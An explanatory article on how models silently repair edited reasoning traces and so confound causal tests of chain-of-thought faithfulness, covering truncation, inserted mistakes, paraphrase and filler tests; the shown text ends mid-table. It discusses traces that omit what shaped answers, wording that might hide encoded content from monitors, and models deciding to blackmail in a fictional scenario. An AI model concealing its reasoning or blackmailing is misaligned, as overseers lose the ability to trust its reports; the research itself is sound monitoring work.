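# How self-repair of edited reasoning traces confounds causal tests of chain-of-thought

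## What an editing test measures, and how repair distorts it

A chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. Writing out the steps helps models with problems that take several operations to solve. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on the question and what the model has written so far. *CausalFlip* (2026) formalizes the idea by treating the output as one sequence, with the intermediate steps followed by the answer.

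Reasoning models are language models trained to write long traces, often with checks and changes of direction. They usually write the trace between two special markers, then write the answer that the user sees (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*).

Because reasoning traces are in ordinary language, many researchers hope to monitor AI systems by reading them. Jia and Mu (2026) point out in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that reading a trace is informative only if its text shapes the answer. A model could write a tidy derivation but compute its answer another way.

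In an editing test, a researcher changes the trace, lets the model finish, and compares the new answer with the old one. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting traces short and inserting mistakes. Jia and Mu start from a question the model answered correctly. They split the trace into steps, alter one, delete everything after it, and have the model continue from the altered step.

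A changed answer suggests that the edited text affects the answer, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may never have used the altered step, or it may have used the step and corrected the error before answering. Researchers call the second possibility self-repair, and it can make a model look far less dependent on its trace than it is.

### One wrong number

Suppose a model is asked how many eggs remain if a cook has 3 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 5. It writes "3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 5 = 31" and answers 31. The experimenter changes the first 36 to 38, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue from the edited trace, "3 × 12 = 38".

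The model may write "38 − 5 = 33" and answer 33, which is called propagation because the inserted error carries forward into a wrong answer. If the model still answers 31 despite the edit, that is a recovery. In an open correction, the model states in the text that a step was wrong and fixes it, for instance by writing that 3 × 12 is 36, not 38. In a silent recovery, it writes "36 − 5 = 31" on the next line without mentioning the 38. Real outputs are often harder to classify than these examples.

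When an experimenter observes silent recovery, there are two possible explanations, and both can produce exactly the same words. In a silent repair, the model used the edited text, detected the error internally and compensated for it without writing the correction down. In a bypass, the model reached 31 without relying on the edited text, perhaps by recomputing 3 times 12 from the question.

A reasoning model can also recover as late as its final answer. In one example, Phan and colleagues inserted "3 + 4 = 6" into a trace. The error carried through the rest of the trace, which ended on $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18.

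### The paths from question to answer

Three causal paths lead to the answer. The first runs directly from the question, because the model can read "3 boxes of 12, 5 used" and compute 31 internally, whatever the trace contains. The second runs from the question through the trace, when the model writes 31 as the last line of its working and then copies it. The third runs from the edited step through the later text in the trace. The number 36 affects the answer mostly through this third path, because the model uses it in "36 − 5 = 31".

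Editing tests grew out of a simpler picture, in which the question leads to the trace and the trace leads to the answer. *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 essay by nostalgebraist, argues that this picture is too strict to expect of any model. The essay imagines a person whose voice is controlled by an experimenter. They hear themselves say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then regain control just in time to name the main language of Paris. If they say "French", their answer is true even though it doesn't follow from their stated reasoning. A model that answers 31 after "3 × 12 = 38" is in much the same position, because it can still read the question and work out the answer directly from it.

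For reasoning models, the diagram needs another variable. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) uses four: the instruction, the long thinking stage, the explanation the model writes for the user, and the answer. The model can therefore repair an edit to the thinking stage later in its thinking, in the explanation, or only in the answer.

### Total effect and fixed-trace effect

In causal inference notation, do(step = "38") means that the experimenter sets the step to 38, regardless of what the model would have written. This differs from collecting traces in which the model wrote 38 itself. In those traces, whatever caused the slip, such as a misreading of the problem, might also have caused the wrong answer. Setting the step by hand cuts the link between the step and its usual causes.

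The total effect is the change in the answer when the experimenter edits a step and the model is free to write everything after it. Models usually sample their text at random, so it is convenient to write the effect as a difference in probability:

total effect = P(33 | do(step = "38")) − P(33 | do(step = "36"))

If the model answers 33 in 20% of runs after the edit and never without it, the total effect is 20 percentage points. This measures how often changing the step would change the answer if the model carried on as usual. Jia and Mu note that this situation arises in deployed systems, for example when a faulty tool output or another model's work lands in the middle of a trace. A measure of the damage such a fault does should include runs in which the model repairs it.

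The fixed-trace effect is the change in the answer when the experimenter edits the step and also sets the rest of the trace:

fixed-trace effect = P(33 | do(step = "38", rest = r′)) − P(33 | do(step = "36", rest = r))

Here r is the rest of the original trace, "36 − 5 = 31", and r′ is whatever the experimenter puts after the edited step. The choice of r′ determines what the experiment measures.

Suppose r′ is the original remainder too. The model then sees "3 × 12 = 38; 36 − 5 = 31" and will probably answer 31. The effect is close to zero, but this doesn't show that the multiplication was unused, because restoring the later text blocks the path through which the product affected the answer. This version of the test measures only the step's influence on the answer beyond its influence through the later text. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls the corresponding quantity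 inside a network a direct effect, meaning the effect of changing one variable while resetting all the others to their original values.

Now suppose r′ is "38 − 5 = 33". The error continues to the end of the trace, so the model has no working left in which to correct it. The effect then shows whether the answer follows the trace as a whole. Holding the trace fixed leaves less opportunity for repair, but the model can still correct the error in the answer itself, as the $18 example shows.

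Statisticians draw similar distinctions in medicine, where a treatment may affect an outcome directly or through an intermediate variable. In *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) write Y(a, m) for the outcome when an experimenter sets both the treatment a and the intermediate variable m. Some of the quantities they study combine one treatment with the value m would have taken under another, and no trial can give the same patient both treatments at once. With a language model, however, a researcher can create such a combination by saving the text that followed one version of a step and pasting it after another.

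*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measures influence within a fixed trace, so the model writes no new text and has no chance to add a correction. Its method, AttriCoT, removes one unit of the trace, such as a sentence, and leaves the others unchanged. It then computes the probability the model assigns to each later unit in the shortened trace, and fits a linear model that scores each earlier unit's influence on every later one. In the egg example, the method would delete "3 × 12 = 36" and measure how much less probable "36 − 5 = 31" becomes. The number of passes through the model grows in proportion to the number of units, so AttriCoT takes much less compute than resampling, where the model writes the rest of the trace again many times. A small drop in probability is still ambiguous, though, because the model can get 36 from the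 question.

### Why the total effect cannot settle reliance

A little arithmetic shows how much repair can hide. Let L be the share of answers that would follow the edit if no repair took place. Let R be the share of those answers that the model repairs. Out of 100 edited traces, 100 × L would lead to 33 without repair, and the model rescues a fraction R of them. The share of answers that the experimenter sees change is therefore

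observed change = L(1 − R)

Suppose the experimenter observes a change in 20% of runs. This result is consistent with L = 0.2 and R = 0, where the model bypasses the step in 80% of runs and never repairs an error. It is also consistent with the opposite account of how the model uses its trace, L = 1 and R = 0.8, where every answer depends on the step but the model repairs 80% of the errors. Some intermediate combinations, such as L = 0.5 and R = 0.6, also produce a 20% change.

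The observed rate of change is a lower bound on L, because 1 − R cannot exceed 1. If 90% of answers follow the edit, then at least 90% of answers depended on the edited text, but a low observed rate is compatible with almost any value of L.

Low rates are common on easy problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Jia and Mu found that the model Gemma-2-9B-IT carried the error into a wrong answer in only 3.9% of continuations. They reason that when a model recovers the correct answer, the written chain did not determine the output. That is true of the edited chain, but it shows that the model doesn't rely on such steps in an unedited chain only if the repair rate R is close to zero. The 3.9% alone would also fit a model that depends on every step and repairs 96% of the errors.

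Comparisons between tasks have the same problem. Jia and Mu applied the same five kinds of text edit to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The error propagated in 22.3% of continuations on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, and they conclude that traces become more load-bearing as tasks get harder for the model. They may well be right, but a model is also worse at repairing a step that it can barely do, so R may fall as difficulty rises, which would raise the observed rate even if L stayed the same. Comparisons between models are confounded in the same way. If two models both have L = 0.9, but one repairs 10% of errors and the other repairs 70%, their observed rates are 81% and 27%, so the model that repairs more errors appears to rely less on its reasoning.

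The formula assumes that answers change only because the model follows the edit. But an edit can also lead the model to an answer, such as 29, that neither version of the trace implies. An experimenter who counts every changed answer will count these as propagation too. It is safer to work out in advance which answer the edit implies and count only that one.

Repair also distorts tests that delete a step instead of falsifying it, since the model can write the missing content again later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Thought Branches* when they studied traces in which models decide to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. When they removed a sentence and resampled the rest, every type of sentence seemed to matter about equally. When they counted only the runs in which the removed content never came back, planning sentences stood out as more important.

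### Dependence on the text and description of the computation

Even a perfect measurement of L would not show whether the reasoning is faithful. Text is load-bearing if it constrains the answer. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in defining it as the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. Jia and Mu state that their test measures only whether text is load-bearing.

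A trace can be faithful even if the model's answer does not depend on it. As nostalgebraist observes, the model may solve an easy problem internally and then write out the same solution twice, once as working and once as an answer. Editing the working would then not change the answer, even though the working was accurate.

A reasoning trace can influence a model's answer while leaving out what shaped the trace. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava report a similar pattern and draw a milder conclusion, that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete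 without being false.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared an editing test with an intervention inside the network. They gave the small model Qwen3-4B chains of invented facts to look up, and designed each edit to imply one particular wrong answer. When they edited the written step, the model gave that answer in 88.2% of cases. When they instead left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations at the step with activations from a run in which the step was different, it gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases. They conclude that text editing overstates causal faithfulness, partly because the model may just be rereading a changed transcript. But some of the gap may come from the internal method, since even replacing the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt, which they treat as the ceiling, changed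 only 83% of answers.

Repair therefore makes an editing test understate how much the model's answer depends on the written reasoning. Rereading may make the test overstate how well that reasoning matches the model's computation. These errors need not cancel, because they concern different quantities.

### Where the term self-repair comes from

The term "self-repair" comes from research on the internal parts of language models. To find out what a part does, researchers ablate it, which means deleting its output or replacing it with the part's output on an unrelated input, and see how the model's prediction changes. Wang and colleagues noticed that when they removed certain parts of GPT-2 Small, other parts took over, and they called this backup behaviour.

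McGrath and colleagues examined the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual-completion prompts. They ablated one layer at a time and measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) of the model's preferred next word. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late layers that normally lowered the preferred word's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, and warned against relying on the total effect of an ablation without checking what changes downstream.

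*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair by how much of an ablated component's contribution later parts of the model make up. Suppose an attention head, one unit of an attention layer, adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word. If ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is the other 0.3. Across many models and ordinary text, the repair was usually partial and varied a great deal from one word to the next. Sometimes it overshot, and the correct word scored higher without the head.

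McGrath and colleagues describe a toy system that passes its input u to an output along a main route and has a backup that supplies u whenever the main route fails. Cutting the main route doesn't change the output, even though the main route had been supplying all of it. The same problem arises with edited text. In the egg example, the question corresponds to u, and it still contains "3 boxes of 12", so the model can restore the 36 that the experimenter removed. The essay by nostalgebraist draws the same comparison and adds that nobody abandons the study of network components because some of them have backups.

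The mechanism does not carry over easily to edited traces. Compensation for an ablated part happens within a single pass through the network, while a model that recovers from an edited trace may first write hundreds of words, and may state that it is correcting a mistake. Components also may not be responding to damage at all. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output even when nothing has been ablated.

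In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually weakened the signal from one or two important neurons in four models that judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on after damage should stay flat at first and then rise as the signal weakens. Instead, 68 of the 81 downstream parts they tested changed steadily with the signal's strength, and 52 of those 68 had been counteracting it. As the signal weakened, those 52 counteracted it less, which from outside looks like compensation. The researchers claim this only for signal strengths within the model's normal range. If they are right, "repair" is a misleading name for much of what happens inside the network, and applying the term to text needs separate evidence.

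The 70% that McGrath and colleagues found is also not an estimate of R for edited traces. They could measure compensation directly by comparing each layer's contribution before and after the ablation. A finished trace doesn't allow that comparison. It shows that the model answered 31, but L and R remain unknown until another experiment separates them.

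## Making the edit: truncation, paraphrase and inserted errors

Most current editing tests derive from four that Lanham and colleagues ran in 2023. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes, reworded the openings, or replaced the entire trace with dots. The model's opportunity for repair depends on both the type of edit and how the experimenter then collects the answer.

### The 2023 set-up

The researchers, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks: school science questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), algebra word problems (AQuA), logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam (LogiQA), the knowledge test MMLU, questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and a text-completion task (HellaSwag). The model wrote 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences, and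 89% had three to six.

To get the model's answer, the researchers added a new turn after the trace that asked, "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?" They wrote the beginning of the reply themselves and compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. The model could therefore reason in the trace but could not write anything more after the question.

They compared the model's answer after each edit with its answer after the full trace, whether or not that original answer was right. An unchanged answer could therefore have been wrong both times. Later studies often keep only questions that the model first answered correctly, so a correct answer after an edit can be described as recovery.

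### Cutting the trace short

In the early answering test, the researchers cut the trace after each sentence, starting from an empty trace, and asked the model for an answer each time. They reasoned that if the model already gives its final answer after two of four sentences, the last two are probably post hoc, meaning the model wrote them after the conclusion was settled.

A score called the area over the curve summarizes the truncation results. The curve plots how often the model gives its original answer against the share of the trace that remains, and the score is the area between this curve and the 100% line. Suppose every trace has four sentences, and the model gives its original answer in 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% of cases when it sees zero, one, two, three and four of them. The gaps below 100% are 50, 40, 20, 10 and 0 points. Averaging each pair of neighbouring gaps gives 45, 30,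 15 and 5. The mean of those is about 24 points, so the score is 0.24.

A task's traces vary in length, so Lanham and colleagues weighted the score for each length by how common that length was. If three quarters of the traces have four sentences and a score of 0.24, and the rest have five sentences and a score of 0.40, the task's score is 0.28.

A score of 0 means cutting the trace never changed the answer. Scores close to 1 are hard to reach, because a model can give its original answer by chance. With five answer options, a model that guessed at random until it saw the last of four sentences would score only 0.70. The table shows the results, including those of the mistake test, which the researchers scored the same way.

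| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

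The scores had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one point, yet the task had the second-highest score. The scores were more closely related to accuracy without a trace. Edits changed the most answers on AQuA and LogiQA, the two tasks on which the model did worst without a trace. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its trace for these tasks because it needed to.

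A shortened trace contains nothing false, so the model has no error to correct, and it can't write the missing steps because it is forced to answer immediately. It can still work them out internally, which one might call silent completion. In the egg example, a trace cut after "3 × 12 = 36" leaves a single subtraction. If the model answers 31, it can evidently do that subtraction without writing it down, but when it had the full trace, it may still have copied the 31 from the last line. On ARC Easy, the model got 96% of questions right with no trace, so truncation could hardly have changed its answers, however it used its traces.

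The same caution applies to the study's best-known finding, that larger models reason less faithfully. To save computing power, the researchers compared models of different sizes only on how often the answer changed between an empty trace and a full one. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks. On six tasks, it changed its answer more often than every other model, including smaller ones, which gained little or nothing from writing a trace. The researchers then tested addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers and found that answers changed less as the models got larger and the sums got easier.

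These results show that larger models need the trace less, but they don't show whether larger models use it less. A model that can add four numbers without a trace may still take the total from the trace when it has written the sum out.

*Drop the Act* (2026) turns early answering into a measurement of a single trace. The method adds an instruction to stop and answer after each step, and records the first step at which the model gives the correct answer, which it calls the commitment point:

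commitment point = min{t : forced answer after step t = correct answer}

It labels every later step performative. But the paper separates this question of timing from whether the visible steps caused the model's internal computation, which is the right way to read early answering in general. A lucky guess can also satisfy the definition, since it requires only one correct answer. A model that guessed independently among four options after each of the first three steps would be right at least once 58% of the time.

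*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the area over the curve for reasoning models. It forces an answer after every 20% of the trace and plots accuracy instead of agreement with the original answer. Questions that the model gets wrong even with the full trace therefore add to the area, so scores from easy and hard tasks are difficult to compare unless the experimenter rescales them.

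### Inserting a mistake

To insert a mistake, Lanham and colleagues gave a separate language model the question and one sentence of the trace, and asked it to rewrite the sentence with at least one error. They put the faulty sentence into the trace, deleted everything after it, and let the assistant write the rest. Then they asked for the answer in a new turn, as before.

In their example, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from the mistake and calculated 20% of 30% as 6%. That was not one of the answer options, and the model chose 4.67%.

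The model could have repaired the error, openly or silently, while writing the rest of the trace. It could also have written 6% and then chosen 7.2% when the researchers asked for its answer.

That last outcome could also have occurred without any repair. The researchers noticed that the model often picks the closest option when its result is missing from the list. In this example, the option closest to 6% is 7.2%, the original answer. If the model had followed the error to the end and then picked the closest option, the experiment would have recorded an unchanged answer. An experimenter can avoid this by including the wrong result among the options or by asking for a free response.

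Some of the mistakes may also have changed nothing. Lanham and colleagues judged that their generator produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, which leaves up to a fifth of the edits in doubt. If q is the share of edits that contain a real mistake, and the others have no effect, the formula for the observed change becomes

observed change = q × L(1 − R)

If q is 0.8, the correction would raise the AQuA score from 0.52 to 0.65 and the ARC Easy score from 0.07 to about 0.09. Edits that failed to introduce a mistake therefore cannot explain why some tasks scored so low.

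Random variation pushes the scores the other way. The model writes the rest of the trace afresh, so it may reach a different answer even when the inserted sentence is harmless. This probably matters most on AQuA, where the model was right only 43% of the time. Random variation may partly explain why the mistake test scored higher than early answering on all eight tasks. But a mistake also pushes the model towards a wrong answer, while truncation only removes support for the original one.

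Lanham and colleagues write that if an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model is probably not ignoring the trace. That inference is sound, apart from random variation. But their score also counts every unchanged answer as a sign of post hoc reasoning, without separating traces that the model repaired from traces that it ignored. This may have mattered only modestly for four-sentence traces from a 2023 assistant, but it matters much more for reasoning models, which write far longer traces and often check their own work.

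von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, show how large. They took correct traces from nine reasoning models, including 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, and edited each trace at five points between 10% and 90% of its length. Some of the edits added a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact or the opening of an unrelated trace. The model then continued freely, eight times per edit. In most conditions, nearly every problem had a majority of correct continuations.

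The text shows that such models often detect the edit, even though they would score close to zero on the 2023 scale and appear to ignore their traces. After the made-up fact, for instance, one model wrote that it wasn't quite right and returned to the problem. Across all nine models, expressions of doubt became more common right after most kinds of edit and returned to normal within about five sentences.

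Training a model for a higher score on the mistake test could therefore succeed by making it worse at correcting errors. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained models to write traces that other models could continue to the same answer. The trained models scored higher on both the early answering and mistake tests, and their traces became shorter and more direct. The researchers read a high mistake score as a sign that the model faithfully follows its trace. But shorter, more direct traces may contain fewer checks, in which case R would have fallen without any change in L.

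In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) changed the scoring to account for self-repair. They inserted a misleading step, such as one that relabels option A as option B, and let the model continue. They counted the trace as faithful only if the model openly corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or left the step uncorrected and changed its conclusion as the edit implied. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average faithfulness rate ranged from 46% to 58% across six models. This scoring doesn't penalize open corrections, but it still counts silent repairs as unfaithful.

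Another adaptation prevents written repair by leaving the rest of the trace unchanged after the edit. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to replace one word of the trace with its opposite, then measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. They tested the same questions in eight languages. On knowledge questions, the one-word mistake changed the answer's probability in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, which has far less text to learn from. They conclude that models rely more on the trace when they cannot recall the answer.

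The model writes nothing in this version, so it cannot correct the error in words. But because the original later steps remain, a small effect could mean either that the model recalled the answer or that it followed those steps. Also, only 49% to 67% of the edits, depending on the language, made a single substitution as instructed.

### Rewording the opening

A model could also use its trace to carry information that human readers would not notice, encoded in its choice of words or punctuation. To test for this, Lanham and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and each time had the original model write the rest. The paraphrasing model did not see the question, so it could not add its own reasoning about it.

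Paraphrasing the traces left accuracy close to the original on almost every task. Accuracy should have dropped if the phrasing carried information that the model needed, so the researchers take this as evidence that hidden content in the wording does not explain why traces improve accuracy.

Repair biases the paraphrase test in the opposite direction. An unchanged answer now counts as evidence that the trace's wording contains no hidden information, rather than as evidence that the model does not rely on its trace, as it does after an inserted mistake. Suppose a model encodes an intermediate result in how it begins its sentences. Paraphrasing the first two sentences erases the encoded result, but the model then writes the third sentence in its own words and can encode the result again. Accuracy does not fall, so the test misses the encoding.

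Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the opening because the model nearly always states its answer near the end of the trace and could have copied it from a full paraphrase. They also checked for signs that the model was rebuilding a message hidden in the wording. If a partial paraphrase destroyed such a message, they expected the share of unchanged answers to stay flat or fall as they paraphrased more sentences. Instead it rose smoothly in most cases, with slight exceptions for six-sentence traces on AQuA and LogiQA. This is evidence against a code that runs through the whole trace, but weaker evidence against one that the model can easily recreate in its last sentence or two.

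Newer studies suggest that a paraphrase changes more than the wording. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the traces of reasoning models, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit, including those that inserted false content. The paraphrases had removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in unedited traces, compared with 7% in the paraphrased text and about 8% in the text the models wrote after it. Seven of the nine models also wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter than before.

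The researchers checked by hand, on 100 traces, that the paraphrases kept the meaning, but paraphrasing still lowered the repair rate. They attribute the fall in accuracy to the models copying a more confident style and no longer checking their work. Without that explanation, the fall could look like evidence of a hidden code.

Resck and colleagues drop the original interpretation and treat a paraphrase as damage to the trace. They paraphrased the first three quarters of each trace and let the model finish it. The answer changed in 16% of cases, compared with 8% for their one-word mistakes. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the model wrote a new ending after a paraphrase but not after a one-word mistake, and a new ending can change the answer.

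*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 2023 interpretation, in which a faithful trace should give the same answer after a paraphrase. A changed answer therefore counts against faithfulness in this study but towards it in the other, although the two teams share several members.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that paraphrasing by a language model cannot reliably remove every kind of encoded content.

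### Replacing the trace with filler

The filler test checks whether a trace might help even if its content were irrelevant, because every extra token gives the model more internal processing before it answers. Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with repeated groups of three dots, from none up to the length of the longest trace for the question. The dots did not improve accuracy on any task, and long runs of them lowered it slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

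Filler contains no statement for the model to correct, but the model still has the question and gains extra positions in which to work on it. It can therefore silently complete the reasoning, as it can after truncation, potentially with more computation. The 2023 result suggests that the model did not use the extra positions. Alternatively, the page-long runs of dots, which are unlike the text in its training data, may have disrupted the model enough to cancel any benefit. The researchers suspected that this disruption caused the small drops.

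*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) warned that larger models might learn to use filler even though the commercial models of the time could not. That has since happened. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without filler before the answer. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, filler that counted from 1 to 300 raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the earliest model to benefit measurably from filler or from repeating the problem.

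Experimenters can no longer assume that a model does no extra reasoning when filler replaces its trace. If the model keeps its answer, it may have used hidden computation that the filler made possible. The effect of filler also varies between models. On arithmetic problems, filler cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 32%, while repeating the problem ten times raised it to 68%. A large drop in accuracy with filler may therefore be due more to the strangeness of the text than to the loss of the reasoning.

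Researchers have responded by varying the filler. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole trace with a single group of three dots, because they found in earlier work that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. This comes close to asking for an answer with no trace, so it limits hidden computation. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) tests models that answer questions about sound, replacing the trace with dummy Latin text in steps of 5%. Answers changed more often as the share of filler grew, and hardly ever after a paraphrase. At the intermediate steps, however, the model may be able to rebuild the missing text from the part of the real trace that remains.

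### Getting an answer after the edit

After making the edit, the experimenter can force an answer at once, let the model continue, or show it the whole edited trace in a new turn. These options can be combined, as in the 2023 mistake test, which let the model continue freely and then used a new turn.

Forcing an answer leaves no room for written repair, and it is cheap, because the model produces only a few tokens. It also allows a finer score than whether the answer changed. If z is the probability of the original answer before the edit and z′ its probability afterwards, Resck and colleagues compute

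Δp = z − z′ and Δlog p = log z − log z′

Suppose the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The answer stays the same, but Δp is 0.19 and Δlog p is 0.21, so the edit had some effect. They prefer the logarithm because Δp cannot exceed z, which would limit the score whenever the model's initial confidence was low.

Forcing an immediate answer, however, tests the model in a situation it rarely encounters. A model that needs three more steps may guess when the experimenter cuts it off, and any change in its answer then reflects the interruption as well as the edit. Forcing also prevents only written repair, so the model may still repair the edited reasoning without writing the correction down.

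Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusion at the end of a reasoning model's thinking, then either forced an immediate answer or let the model write an explanation first. For four of the six models, the two methods gave different answers on about 30% of GPQA questions. When the altered conclusion was a bare assertion, a 7-billion-parameter model followed it 77% of the time when forced to answer immediately and 23% of the time when allowed to explain first.

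QwQ-32B, by contrast, followed the bare assertion in only 12% of immediate answers and 17% of explained ones, so making it answer immediately did not make it follow the edit more often. It may have silently repaired the conclusion or ignored it. It may also have relied on the rest of its thinking, which the researchers had left intact and which still supported the original answer.

Letting the model continue is closest to what would happen in practice after an error in a trace, and it measures the total effect of the edit. The experimenter can also count any corrections the model makes openly in the text. However, the result mixes the model's reliance on the trace with its repair of the edit, and the new text varies from run to run, so each edit needs several continuations.

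Experimenters who want the model to continue must still decide what to do with the original later steps. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026) corrupt a step and delete everything after it. Leaving the later steps in place would give the model a correct version to copy.

With a new turn, researchers can ask for every answer in the same words however the trace ends, whether it is truncated, paraphrased or filler. This may be why Lanham and colleagues used a new turn throughout. But it also encourages the model to reconsider the question. Jia and Mu prefer forced continuation for this reason, arguing that a new turn lets the model derive the answer from the question. The model can still do this under forced continuation, though without the encouragement, because the question remains in its context.

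Reasoning models write a separate answer after their thinking, which works somewhat like a new turn. The model in the $18 example recovered in that answer, and Phan and colleagues found that such late recoveries are common. They tested three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family on GSM8K problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the inserted error was still in the thinking when it ended, but the model gave the correct answer. Open corrections made up less than 6%. An experimenter would have recorded most of these runs as propagation by looking only at the thinking, and as recoveries by looking only at the answer.

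## Choosing the error: what makes a model likely to fix it

A model repairs some errors far more often than others, so the experimenter's choice of error partly determines the result. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 recovered from one kind of wrong number in GSM8K traces 95% of the time, but from another kind only 26% of the time.

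### Checking that the error would change the answer

Before running a test, the experimenter should carry the error through the rest of the original trace and check that the final answer changes. In the egg example, changing 36 to 38 changes the answer from 31 to 33. But if the question were only whether the cook has more than 30 eggs left, the answer would be yes either way, and a model that carried the error to the end would look as if it had recovered.

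Edits that cannot change the answer inflate the measured recovery rate. Suppose 20 of 100 edits are of this kind, and the model recovers from 40 of the other 80. The true recovery rate is 50%, but an experimenter who counts correct answers across all 100 edits will report 60%.

Yee and colleagues used a program to change numbers in traces, then checked every edit by hand. The program sometimes picked a number that didn't matter, such as the label of a step or the 7 in "horse #7". The researchers discarded unsuitable edits, which left between 196 and 295 of the original 300 traces in each condition.

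Another approach is to work out the whole faulty solution in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) changed one value in a correct GSM8K solution, recalculated that step, and carried the new value forward to a wrong final answer. This confirms that the error changes the final answer and shows which answer to count as propagation of the error.

### Visible corrections and unexplained recoveries

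Yee and colleagues counted recoveries separately depending on whether the text contained a correction. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of arithmetic word problems: MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K. For each model and dataset, they collected 300 valid traces that ended in the correct answer. They changed a number in each trace, deleted everything after it, let the model continue, and then asked for a single final number. Three annotators classified the responses by hand because the researchers could not get a language model to do it accurately.

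The study calls a recovery faithful if the text shows the model returning to the right value, and unfaithful if the right value reappears without explanation or after incoherent text. "Visible correction" and "unexplained recovery" are clearer names, since neither category directly measures how well the text reflects the model's internal process.

Visible corrections include those in which the model never mentions a mistake, as when it writes "3 × 12 = 38" and then "3 × 12 = 36". The study's rates of visible correction are therefore upper limits on the rate of open correction, in which the model does mention the mistake.

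### The size of the error

In the first experiment, the researchers added either 1 or 101 to the same number in the same trace. In the egg example, this would turn 36 into 37 or 137. All three models recovered more often from the larger error on every dataset. These are the results for GSM8K:

| Model | Error | All recoveries | Visible corrections | Unexplained recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
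| GPT-4 | +101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
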